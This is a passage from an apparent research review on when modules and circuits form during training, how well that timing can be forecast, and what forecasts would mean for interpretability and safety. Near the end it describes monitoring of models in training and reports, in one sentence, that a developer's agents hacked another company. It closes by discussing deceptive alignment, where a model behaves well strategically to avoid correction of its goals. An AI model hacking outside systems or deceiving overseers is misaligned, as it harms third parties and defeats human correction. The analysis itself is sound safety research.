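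Some features were present in the random starting network. These mostly respond to particular tokens. They dropped sharply around step 128, recovered and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually. Feature directions also turned by close to 90 degrees around this point.

Before step 1,000, the model's loss fell quickly as the model learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow one another. Ge and colleagues suggest that models learn these simple statistics before they develop most of their features.

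This helps to interpret the jumps that Li and Li observed, which came more than 900 steps earlier. Choosing "boys" after "those" requires knowing only which words follow each other, whereas the adjective task requires the model to look back past another word. The first two tasks may therefore have come to share neurons because both depend on the same simple statistics. If so, we can learn little from the early jumps about modules for more complicated skills.

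More complex features tended to appear later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked. Complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Particular kinds of feature emerged in a clearer order. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features related to induction and to the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (about 21 to 210 billion tokens). The first induction heads in the previous section appeared much earlier, but they were measured in a smaller Pythia. One possible reason for the gap is that a general copying mechanism forms first and features for particular kinds of repetition continue to develop afterwards.

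Features for whole subjects also seem to form late. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) gave exam questions to 25 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. Fewer than 3% of the subject concepts they tracked were active during the first 1,000 steps. Most became active between steps 5,000 and 40,000 (10 to 84 billion tokens), although the active share fell by 32 percentage points partway through before rising by 56.

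These dates are probably too late. Sawmya and colleagues identified the concepts using only the final checkpoint, then looked for the same directions at earlier ones. Ge and colleagues found that features continue to rotate after they form, so Sawmya and colleagues could have missed early versions of a concept that pointed in a different direction. The crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a direction for every checkpoint, but it can track features only at the checkpoints researchers include.

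### When expert routing settles

Mixture-of-experts models make one part of this question easier to measure, because the router's choices show which groups of neurons process each token. Researchers can pass the same text through an early checkpoint and the final model, then calculate what proportion of the chosen experts are the same, a measure called router saturation.

*OLMoE* (2024) reports the most widely used figures. Its model has 64 experts per layer and chooses eight for each token, so two random choices would agree on 12.5% of experts on average. After 20 billion of more than 5 trillion training tokens, the choices in the most settled layer already matched about 60% of the final model's. Agreement reached about 80% after 40% of training. Later layers settled sooner than earlier ones.

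Newer models show the same general pattern at different speeds. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) found up to about 60% agreement after 5% of training in models with 158 million and 679 million parameters. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), agreement rose sharply within the first few thousand steps, and most layers passed 70% by the middle of training. The runs differ so much in length that percentages of training are hard to compare, but much of the routing settled early in every case.

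Experts can still learn from the tokens they receive after routing has stabilised, and *Ban&Pick* (2025) argues that routers therefore settle too soon. An expert that later becomes especially useful may still receive only the share of tokens that the router gave it early on. The balancing term in the loss, which keeps all the experts in use, makes this more likely.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) measured whether high router scores for an expert correlated with strong activity inside that expert at eleven OLMoE checkpoints. For one of the two signals measured, the correlation rose until step 20,000, or about 84 billion tokens. For the other, it was already close to its peak at the first checkpoint, step 5,000. Both correlations then declined but stayed positive. Routers and experts were therefore still adjusting to each other after much of the routing had settled.

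The experts may not specialise in every subject, either. *Output Dilution* (2026) measured how accurately moral content could be read from each OLMoE expert at eleven checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, average accuracy was already 92.1% in the best layer, and 1,006 of the model's 1,024 experts exceeded 75%. The differences between them stayed very small throughout training, so this information never became concentrated in a few experts.

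This is evidence against moral specialists in OLMoE, but it doesn't show that all the experts have the same function. Each expert receives information from earlier layers, so a probe may detect moral content that the expert merely passes on. Ablating experts would show whether some matter more than others for moral judgements. Router saturation shows where tokens go, but not what the experts do with them.

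### Early groups and later skills

These measurements give very different dates for specialisation. In tokens, they are approximately:

| Change | Model | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two grammar tasks share neurons | Pythia 410M | 0 |
| Their overlap jumps | Pythia 410M | 0.04–0.05 and 0.16–0.17 |
| Most features begin to form | Pythia 160M and 6.9B | 2 |
| Functions of neuron groups start to change slowly | T5 and Switch Transformer | Up to 8 |
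| Functions of individual neurons do the same | T5 and Switch Transformer | Up to 39 |
| Most subject concepts become active | Pythia 12B | 10–84 |
| Up to 60% of routing matches the final model | OLMoE | 20 or earlier |

The dates need not conflict, because the neurons in different groups have different things in common. Neurons can respond to the same words before a model has learned anything, and to the same subject before the model can reason about it. For example, a model that recognises a text about falling objects may still be unable to predict which object will break.

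Zhang and colleagues' results support this distinction. In the lowest expert layer of their Switch Transformer, tests involving similar words soon relied on the same experts and continued to do so. In higher layers, the link between word similarity and shared experts was close to zero by the end of training. Three of those layers had grouped similar words early on, then gradually stopped. Some early groups may therefore be temporary groupings of similar words rather than early versions of the final modules.

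Representing a subject may also take less capacity than reasoning about it. Sawmya and colleagues found that about 95% of their subject concepts were active in the finished Pythia 410M, including most of those for physics. Li and Li report no groups of neurons for physical reasoning in a model of that size. These results are consistent with this explanation, but the two studies used different tests, and Li and Li trained their own model only briefly.

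Plausibly, then, coarse groups form early, and groups for particular kinds of reasoning form only as the model learns to reason. The second claim is still mostly a hypothesis. The comparison with GPT-2 can't show whether the model lacked those groups or the method had nothing to measure, and Li and Li have not yet observed a model learning physical reasoning.

A better test would run the 46 tasks of Han and colleagues on many checkpoints of one capable model. It would also need measures that don't depend on correct answers, such as which neurons are active together. If those measures showed the reasoning groups before accuracy rose, the groups would have formed before the skill. If every measure showed the groups only alongside correct answers, the case that they form with the skill would be much stronger.

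## How well can the timing be predicted in advance?

Nearly every transformer with at least two attention layers forms induction heads, so predicting that one will do so is easy. Predicting when is harder. A useful forecast of a formation time has to meet four conditions:

1. Someone issues it before the event.
2. It names a measure and a threshold.
3. It gives an error in steps or tokens.
4. It beats a simple baseline, such as assuming the same number of tokens as in the last run.

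Detecting a transition as it happens doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does fitting a formula to finished runs to explain when their transitions occurred. A stricter test is to fit the formula to some finished runs and predict the others. Nam and colleagues did something similar when they calibrated their equation on one parity task and used it to predict when learning would start in a network with five tasks. The strictest test is to forecast a run that has not started. Li and Li have registered such a forecast for their 2.8-billion-parameter model, but it gives an order of events rather than a date.

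### Induction heads and the size of each update

The most direct formula comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. At each checkpoint, they recorded the best head's attention score on the repeated-token test. They then fitted three straight lines to the curve and took the first corner, where the score starts to rise, as the formation time. If each update uses *B* passages of *C* tokens, the number of updates before that corner is about

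*U* = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Doubling the batch size *B* therefore makes induction heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens.

The fit used 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts are a number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update. Researchers know the tokens per update in advance, and that number varied more than a thousandfold, so the two counts would correlate even if the formula predicted updates badly. In a better test, Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula with a fifth of the models left out. The formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates among the models left out.

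They also trained six combinations of batch size and context length with three seeds each. Putting those settings into the formula gives the following errors:

| Batch size | Context length | Observed updates (average) | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 16,000 | −21% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,800 | +1% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,900 | −10% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,900 | −34% |
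| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,350 | +39% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | under 1% |

When batch size or context length changes between runs, the formula can be far more accurate than the baseline, which assumes the same token count as in the last run. The six observed dates range from 21 million to 426 million tokens, so the baseline could be wrong by a factor of 20. If batch size and context length stay the same, the last run's date is the better forecast, because the typical spread between seeds was only 2% to 16%.

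The comparison also favors the formula, because the fit included one seed of each combination. The researchers trained 29 of the models themselves, all from the GPT-2 family and with the same peak learning rate. The other six were Pythia models.

Two studies discussed earlier allow a rough check of the formula on runs it was not fitted to. Hoogland and colleagues trained a small model on about 102,000 tokens per step. For any context length between 256 and 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads form after 1,200 to 2,100 steps, but they formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, so the prediction is at least four times too early. Olsson and colleagues' small models used about a million tokens per step. For context lengths up to 8,192, the formula predicts 380 to 900 steps, and the transition began at around 1,000. The error for Hoogland and colleagues' model may be due to its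 unusual design, since it had no MLP layers and far fewer parameters than any model in the fit. Vocabulary could also matter, as Aoyama and colleagues expect.

Model size had no detectable effect on when modules formed, but the estimate is uncertain enough that a hundredfold increase in size could still multiply or divide the formation time by up to about 1.8.

When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, the score rose faster, but the date when induction heads formed did not change significantly. In a further experiment with 60 models, they controlled how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it again. If a token reappears at one position in ten, the fitted boundary for forming induction heads is a reliability of about 37%. At one position in a hundred, it is about 89%. This boundary predicts whether the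 heads form, but not when they form.

### Longer contexts can help or hinder

Theoretical work on simpler tasks predicts the opposite effect of context length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a stripped-down transformer that sees a list of items with labels and has to recall the label of one item. They proved that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the number of pairs. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small transformers on a similar task and found an even steeper increase in the time needed to reach 5% accuracy. Doubling the context length has these effects:

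| Study | Training needed, in updates |
|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues, proof for long contexts | 4 times as much |
| Zucchet and colleagues, recall task | 4.8 times as much |
| Aoyama and colleagues, language models | 0.65 times as much |

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right position harder to find among the others, but in ordinary text it also adds tokens to each update and contains more repeated pairs. Recall tasks isolate the first effect, whereas the other two seem to outweigh it in their language models. A forecaster therefore has to know which effects will be stronger before choosing a formula.

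The proof also predicts that attention to the previous position forms last in the simplified transformer, whereas previous-token heads became visible first in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. In the simplified transformer, the second layer can start learning first because even an untrained first layer passes on a faint trace of the right item. Previous-token heads may form earlier on ordinary text because they help with common phrases.

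A theory can correctly predict that a change will lengthen the wait before a module forms, but be wrong about how much. In the simplest model that Zucchet and colleagues analysed, the wait grows with the square root of *d*, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, so quadrupling *d* doubles the wait. In a standard two-layer transformer on a more realistic version of the same task, quadrupling *d* made the wait about six times as long. The exponents also changed with the optimizer and the architecture. Zucchet and colleagues fitted these power laws after their experiments had finished, so a forecast for a new architecture would need new measurements.

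### Early signs of grokking

Before a network groks, its training accuracy is already near 100%, so it can't be used to predict grokking. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for signs in the learning curve of the first few epochs. They split the curve into fast and slow oscillations and found that certain slow ones indicate that the network will grok if training continues for much longer. Researchers can use this to avoid long runs with unsuitable settings, but not to predict when the network will grok.

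*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes an alarm based on how much the order of two updates affects the resulting weights. The method updates the weights on one random batch and then on another, returns to the original weights, and repeats the two updates in reverse order. Both orders would lead to the same weights if each batch's gradient were the same everywhere, so the distance between the two results, adjusted for step size, indicates how strongly the loss landscape curves. The alarm goes off when this adjusted distance exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value. A network counts as having grokked when its test accuracy reaches 98% in three consecutive tests.

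One task was to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and the other was to track the depth of nested brackets. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked, and in all 15 bracket runs with listed results. But the same alarm step could precede very different grokking steps, even when the runs differed only in their seed:

| Task | Learning rate | Alarm | Grokking |
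|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 0.0005 | Step 1,500 | Step 4,000 |
| Commands | 0.0005 | Step 1,500 | Step 16,000 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | Step 200 | Step 2,900 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | Step 200 | Step 4,400 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | Step 200 | Step 7,500 |

Xu also fitted a law to the lead time, which is the number of steps between the alarm and grokking. For the command task it is

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

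The fit explains 99% of the variation, but mostly because of how lead time is calculated. When the alarm comes early, the lead time nearly equals the grokking step, so the two rise together whatever the alarm measures. Xu treats an exponent above 1 as a general property of grokking, but an alarm that went off at step 1,500 in every run would also produce one.

The law can't serve as a forecast either, because it requires the grokking step as an input. Working backwards from the alarm doesn't give a unique grokking step, since an alarm at step 1,750 would fit grokking at about step 6,200 or about step 27,000. For networks that grok after about step 39,000, the law gives an alarm step before the start of training.

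False alarms are another concern. In earlier experiments on remainder addition, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, which is more than the tenfold increase the alarm requires. Still, interventions suggest that the link between curvature and grokking is more than a coincidence. Adding mild noise that increased the curvature measure made grokking happen earlier on both tasks, and suppressing updates outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented it.

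Hidden progress measures, such as those of Nanda and colleagues, track the circuit itself as it grows, so they should be better for estimating when the jump will happen. Course notes from Bau Lab claim that such tracking could predict grokking 2,000 epochs early, but they don't describe any forecast made during a training run. They also list predicting the timing of new mechanisms from early signals as an open question.

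Grokking may also be a poor model for larger systems. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

### Abilities and the structure of data

Researchers can also predict when an ability will appear without identifying the module behind it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) does this with fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task. On school mathematics problems and exam questions, accuracy barely improves until a model's general pretraining loss is low enough, then begins to climb. Fine-tuning shifts this turning point to weaker models, and more fine-tuning data shifts it further. The method fits a function to this shift and uses it to predict the turning point for models that see only a few examples in their prompt.

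This forecast is for a specific measure, but its timing is given as a level of pretraining loss, and it compares different models rather than steps within one run. Converting that loss into a number of training tokens requires a second forecast. If a model's loss fell by 3% with each doubling of its training data, a 3% error in the predicted loss would make the predicted number of tokens wrong by a factor of two.

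In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied how changing the data shifts the turning point. They trained transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Each entity could have only some of its class's properties. For example, a man could walk but a telephone could not. Once a model had learned the grammar and these restrictions, it suddenly began to improve at narrower tasks, such as unscrambling sentences.

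Percolation theory studies when scattered links join into one large cluster. Here, each valid pairing of an entity and a property is a link. If a model has seen "tall man", "tall woman" and "the woman walks", a chain connects "man" to "walks", although the model has never seen them together. With few links, most chains are short. Beyond a critical number of links, a large share of the entities and properties become connected, and the model has evidence that they belong to the same class.

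In the standard theory of random links between two groups of sizes *n* and *m*, the critical number of links is about √(*nm*). One class in the artificial language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its critical number is about 400, less than 2% of the 24,300 links that the language allows within the class. With four times as many properties, the critical number would double.

Such a rule predicts the ratio between two times in training. To predict the actual training step, a researcher would still have to measure how quickly the network learns links in at least one run. Lubana and colleagues report that their model predicts the shifts in timing they observed when they changed the language. Predicting the timing for ordinary text is much harder, because nobody can draw its complete graph of entities and properties.

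### Variation between seeds

When the same settings produce different dates, even a perfect formula based on those settings will miss. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained 40 networks on remainder addition that differed only in their seeds. They summarised each run with 14 measurements of its weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats training as a series of jumps between a few unobserved states. The networks took three routes from the first state:

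| Runs | Average epoch of convergence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,810 |
| 34 | 2,950 |
| 4 | 5,450 |

Always predicting epoch 2,950 would be right on average for most runs but would miss four of them by about 2,500 epochs. The route a run took was associated with how much the overall size of the weights fell soon after memorisation, so an early measurement might help identify slow runs. Hu and colleagues did not test this. They related convergence time to the states a run visited over its whole course, and they explicitly say that they were not forecasting.

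Seeds don't always matter this much. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed one route. When the researchers removed two components that stabilise its training, the runs split into a faster group that converged after about 3,500 steps on average and a slower group that took about 7,300, so an average over all the runs would not describe either group. Changes that stabilised training also made grokking less sensitive to the seed. The amount of variation between seeds therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

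The spread in timing also differs between circuits. For induction heads, it is typically 2% to 16%, which is small enough for useful forecasts. But in Xu's command task, three seeds grokked at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000 with a learning rate of 0.0005. With a learning rate of 0.0001, all three grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200. A forecast should therefore give a range based on several seeds at the planned learning rate, since a range from one rate may be far too narrow at another.

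High learning rates can make it unclear which step to count as the date. One bracket network first reached 98% accuracy at step 900 but did not hold it for three consecutive tests until step 11,900. The effect of data order is also hard to separate from other causes. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, changing the seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the results can't show which one made a run take a slower route.

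### Known and unknown circuits

Researchers can predict when a known circuit will form because they can measure it while it is still weak. For example, on the S-shaped curve from the first section, the group of neurons gets 1.8% of digits right at step 1,000 and 4.7% at step 2,000. On this kind of curve, the ratio of right to wrong answers grows by a constant factor, here 2.7 every 1,000 steps. Extending that growth from step 2,000 correctly predicts, 3,000 steps in advance, that the group will reach the 50% threshold at step 5,000.

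However, the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the two scores. If each were off by a tenth, in opposite directions, the forecast would fall anywhere between about step 4,400 and step 5,900. It would also fail if growth stopped following the curve, for example because another skill began to compete for the same weights.

This method requires a test that researchers can use before the circuit works. For induction heads, they can apply the repeated-token test to every head without knowing which ones will form the circuit. For remainder addition, Nanda and colleagues had to work out which frequencies the finished network used before they could build their test. Zucchet and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of progress measures, which researchers can usually derive only after an ability has appeared.

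An unknown circuit has no early score to extrapolate from. General signals such as the loss, the local learning coefficient or the curvature alarm can show that something in the network is changing, but not which function is forming or when it will pass a threshold. A large model probably has many modules at different stages of growth, and a single number for the whole network combines them.

Researchers can identify a circuit in one training run and then look for it in later ones. Lubana and colleagues suggest finding out what a group of suddenly improving tasks has in common, building a test for that shared regularity, and using the test to predict when the tasks will improve in another run. This could work for repeated runs of similar models, but it helps little with a module that appears for the first time in a model larger than any before it. Fine-tuning smaller models on the task might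 still give some warning in that case, because it requires no knowledge of the circuit. It does require examples of the task, so someone must have thought of the task in advance.

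## What would a timing prediction do for interpretability and safety?

A forecast of when a module will form is useful only if someone would act differently because of it. It might help researchers choose which checkpoints to study, decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities, or change the model's training before a structure becomes hard to alter. It might also help them judge whether a model will learn its intended goals before it understands its own training. Researchers would need different levels of accuracy for each of these, and may be able to do some of them without a forecast.

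### Reading structures as they form

Most interpretability research examines the features and circuits of finished networks. Developmental interpretability, a research programme that began in 2023, studies how they form during training. Its working hypothesis is that sudden transitions produce enough of a network's structure that researchers can understand the whole network by studying those transitions, much as biologists study embryos to understand adult animals. If researchers knew when a transition would occur, they would know which checkpoints to save and where in the network to look.

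The programme's proponents expect transitions to be easy to find because large-scale measurements change sharply during them. They also expect transitions to be similar across networks, as organs are across mice. They take their mathematics from singular learning theory, which describes how an idealised Bayesian learner can jump between kinds of solution as it sees more data. Transitions in a training run may be a different phenomenon, because a run follows a single path through the possible weights. The proponents call the connection between the two a conjecture.

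In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, gives another reason to look at training. A finished network can contain vestigial structures, which developed early and no longer matter. For example, performance improved when researchers prevented some image classifiers from developing neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, even though such neurons can seem necessary. Saphra argues that ablation at the end of training can mislead too, because removing a neuron that interacts strongly with the rest of the network damages it regardless of the neuron's own function.

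Timing can also help check whether a structure is responsible for an ability, because the two should then appear at about the same time. In masked language models, syntactic attention structure developed first, and the models' grasp of difficult grammar improved quickly right afterwards. Many things change at once during training, so seeing two changes together in a single run is weak evidence that they are connected. Saphra proposes comparing runs that differ only in their seed. If a circuit forms at a different step in each of 20 runs and the ability follows it every time, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

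All of this requires only checkpoints from the right period, not a forecast. A forecast would reduce the number of checkpoints to save, but Saphra describes a more basic obstacle, which is that companies rarely give outside researchers intermediate checkpoints, and access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer.

It is also unclear whether a structure is easiest to interpret as it forms. The induction circuits that Xu followed changed many of their heads during training, so some of the heads a researcher studied when a circuit formed would later have done something else. The early circuit may be simpler, but an explanation of it may not fit the finished model.

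### Are modular networks easier to interpret?

The case for interpretability also assumes that modules help people understand a network. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, tested this by training networks to be modular. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into *k* groups, paired each input group with an output group, and calculated

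C = (sum of squared weights within pairs) / (sum of all squared weights)

Random weights split into *k* equal groups give a C of about 1/*k*. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, reached only about 0.6 with two groups, where chance is 0.5, even though a clustering algorithm had chosen the groups. Ordinary training had therefore separated the groups very little. The researchers then fixed the groups arbitrarily and added a reward for a high C to the training objective.

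With four groups, some became necessary and sufficient for recognising a class. For example, the network could recognise deer with only one group active, and failed to without it. To estimate how much of the network a researcher would have to study, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that did not contribute to recognising a given class and counted the parameters that remained. The remaining circuits were on average 61.25% larger in the ordinary network than in the modular one, ranging from 33% to 90% by class. On handwritten digits, the average difference was about 38%.

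Some of the reduction may follow directly from the reward. With four equal groups, only a quarter of the possible connections lie within a pair, so a network that suppresses the others has fewer left to include in a circuit. An equally sparse network without groups would be a better comparison. Circuit size is also a proxy, as Golechha and colleagues acknowledge. A smaller circuit should take less work to study, but they did not test whether people understood it better.

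The results for a language model are harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, with four groups in its MLP layers, on Wikipedia text. They took examples that the full model predicted correctly, kept one group active at a time, and counted how many groups failed on each example. All four failed on about 30% of examples in the ordinary model but on only about 1% in the modular one. The researchers conclude that most predictions in the modular model need just one or two groups. However, if only one group fails on an example, the other three must each succeed alone, so they are redundant on that example, which doesn't show that the groups have divided the work.

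Golechha and colleagues also tried training networks normally for a while before adding the reward, and the length of the delay made no difference to their results. So someone who wants a modular network may not need to add the reward at any particular time, at least in the small networks they tested.

### How often should developers test a model?

If developers test a model at regular intervals, a fast change can begin and end between two tests. Suppose they test every 5,000 steps, and a dangerous ability rises from 10% to 90% of its final score over 500 steps. The chance that a test falls inside the change is 500/5,000, or one in ten. Otherwise, the developers see a low score followed by a high one. They discover the ability an average of 2,250 steps after the change has ended, and they have no checkpoint that shows it in progress.

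To get about five measurements during the change, they would have to test every 100 steps. A forecast would let them do so only around the expected date:

| Plan | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every 5,000 steps | 20 |
| Every 100 steps | 1,000 |
| Every 5,000 steps, and every 100 around a forecast accurate to within 2,000 steps | About 65 |
| The same, with a forecast accurate to within 10,000 steps | About 225 |

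Even an imprecise forecast would save most of the work, but another method would take less work and needs no forecast. The developers could save a checkpoint every 100 steps and still test only every 5,000. If the score jumped between two tests, they could test the checkpoint halfway between them, then keep halving the interval that contains the jump. Six further tests would locate the jump to within 100 steps, and a few more would show how the score changed during it. Including the regular tests, the total is about 30. If the score had not changed between two tests, they could delete the checkpoints in between, so they would never need to store more than about 50 extra checkpoints.

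This method misses any rise in a score that reverses before the next test, and developers find out late about the changes it does catch. The delay matters little if they only want to understand a circuit, but it matters more if the model can already act on the outside world while it trains.

The problem may also be smaller than the example suggests. A critic of developmental interpretability estimates that every known transition takes at least about 5% of training on a logarithmic axis. In a run of 100,000 steps, a transition that began at step 10,000 would then last until at least step 17,800, so testing every 5,000 steps would catch it. Transitions near the start would take fewer steps, but 20 tests, each at a step number 1.78 times the previous one, would catch those too. The estimate is rough, however. For example, the jumps in neuron overlap that Li and Li measured seemed to take only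 one or two steps.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to training itself, specifically to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that developers prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any such run with a frontier model. OpenAI treats complete safety cases as an aspiration because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

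The evidence in a safety case comes from particular checkpoints, but training continues after them. A test at step 20,000 supports a claim about step 25,000 only if nothing relevant changes in between. Developers could use a reliable forecast of such changes to decide how long to rely on the test. If a circuit that the safety case depends on will probably form between steps 22,000 and 24,000, they should repeat the test after step 24,000. But a forecast covers only the circuits that someone thought to include, so the old evidence may no longer hold even if no change was forecast.

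OpenAI already combines monitoring, alignment training and security measures that limit what its models can access. Monitoring is the closest alternative to a forecast, because it detects problems as they occur. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring of models in training after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing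 power as the activity it monitors.

Such a system only has to detect harmful actions, or the internal activity that accompanies them, so it can work without a prediction of when a circuit will form, or even evidence that the circuit exists. However, it can't respond to a circuit that has formed but has not yet affected anything the classifiers detect. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. This is closer to forecasting, but it is useful only if the larger model develops similarly to the smaller ones.

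By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. The company also gave outside assessors access to training checkpoints. One assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will focus on monitoring and debugging training runs, according to thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This work could test whether signals inside a network give earlier warning than its behaviour.

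Another proposal would tie reviews to capability instead of training steps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set limit, measured by perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss and measures how well it predicts text. Overall loss usually falls smoothly, so developers could predict fairly well when a model would reach such a limit. But a new circuit may barely affect the average loss over all text, so perplexity could miss it. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

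### Changing training before a structure sets

A forecast would be more valuable if training could be steered only at certain times. A critical learning period is a stretch of training when a network needs particular data, or the freedom to change, and can't fully make up for missing either later. Saha and colleagues found something similar when they froze individual layers for parts of training. Saphra says that small events early in training can push a model in a direction it can't recover from. In her experience, starting with a simple task does lasting harm when researchers scale up training. But she adds that early events she expects to matter sometimes don't.

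*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing on safety directly. They trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They supplemented ordinary safe text with harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers and conversations in which harmful requests were refused. In some versions, they also inserted a marker into harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the marker with such text. They introduced this safety material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Without it, the models trained only on safe text.

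The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation and before any further training, the models that received the material from 20% or 60% onwards were the safest, and the model that never received it was the least safe. The middle starting points were also safest after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. But when the models used a search that rejected continuations likely to contain the harmful-text marker, starting at the beginning worked best.

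Safety training often wears off when developers fine-tune a model on something harmless, so Sam and colleagues repeated the tests after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Their results for ordinary generation are not entirely clear, because the best start was 20% to 60% according to the paper's summary but 0% or 20% according to its description of the plotted results. A start at 20% is the only one consistent with both accounts.

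The experiment varied the amount of safety material along with the timing. A model that started at 0% trained on the new mixture for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. The earliest start had the most safety material but didn't win every test, so the amount alone can't explain the advantage of starting later. It could still explain part of the difference between 20% and 60%. The reported variation seems to come from generating text several times with the same model, since the search method, which involves no randomness, shows no variation. Another training run might therefore rank the starting points differently.

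Even if the results hold up, they don't show that the interventions' success depended on whether they came before or after a module formed, because Sam and colleagues did not track module formation. The interventions also started at 120 and 360 billion tokens, far too late to test the effect of early circuits such as induction heads, which formed within the first few billion tokens in most models. They found that starting earlier made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's final layer, so timing affected the model's representations as well as its answers.

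Filtering harmful text out of the data before training avoids the question of timing, because the model never sees the material. But it may leave the model with a poor understanding of what is harmful. Sam and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, which would be consistent with the poor result of their own model trained only on safe text. Adding explanations partway through training might avoid that problem, but developers could find a good time to start by trial and error, without predicting when any structure forms.

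Fine-tuning a model on one harmful task can make it misbehave on others, which is known as emergent misalignment. If this wider misbehaviour appeared abruptly, developers would want to stop training just before it, or at least save checkpoints before and after it. They would have to check that the abruptness was not an artefact of a strict test, as in the earlier example of flawless strings of digits.

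A more ambitious hypothesis, based on the idea that brains operate near a transition between order and disorder, predicts that safety training during a transition would need 10 to 100 times less feedback than the same training after the model has settled. Its proponent offers the figure as a guess to be tested. A good test would identify a transition, apply the same intervention before, during and after it, and train all the models for the same length of time after the intervention. Otherwise, later interventions might look more effective only because the models had less time to forget them.

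### Goals before understanding?

Timing has a different role in arguments about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend but behaves well during training because it understands that they would otherwise change it. If a model reaches this understanding while its goals are still slightly wrong, it can behave perfectly for strategic reasons, so its loss falls and little error remains to correct the goals. A model that acquired the intended goals first would have no reason to deceive anyone. The argument resembles the race between pathways, in which the first pathway to form removes the error that would have trained the others.

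The order of two formation times therefore matters more than either exact time. A forecast accurate only to within 10,000 steps would be enough if the two events were 50,000 steps apart.

The argument assumes that goals stop changing once the model behaves well, but in grokking, weight decay kept changing the network long after its training error had almost vanished. Further training might also favour honest goals over strategic behaviour if honesty required smaller weights, or favour strategic behaviour if that required smaller weights. The order would then matter less than what training does over the long run.

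That order may also be wrong for a language model. Pretraining text probably describes how developers train such models, so a model could learn about training before reinforcement learning has given it any stable goals. A model might also develop both gradually rather than as separate events, and understand training well enough to deceive some tests but not others.

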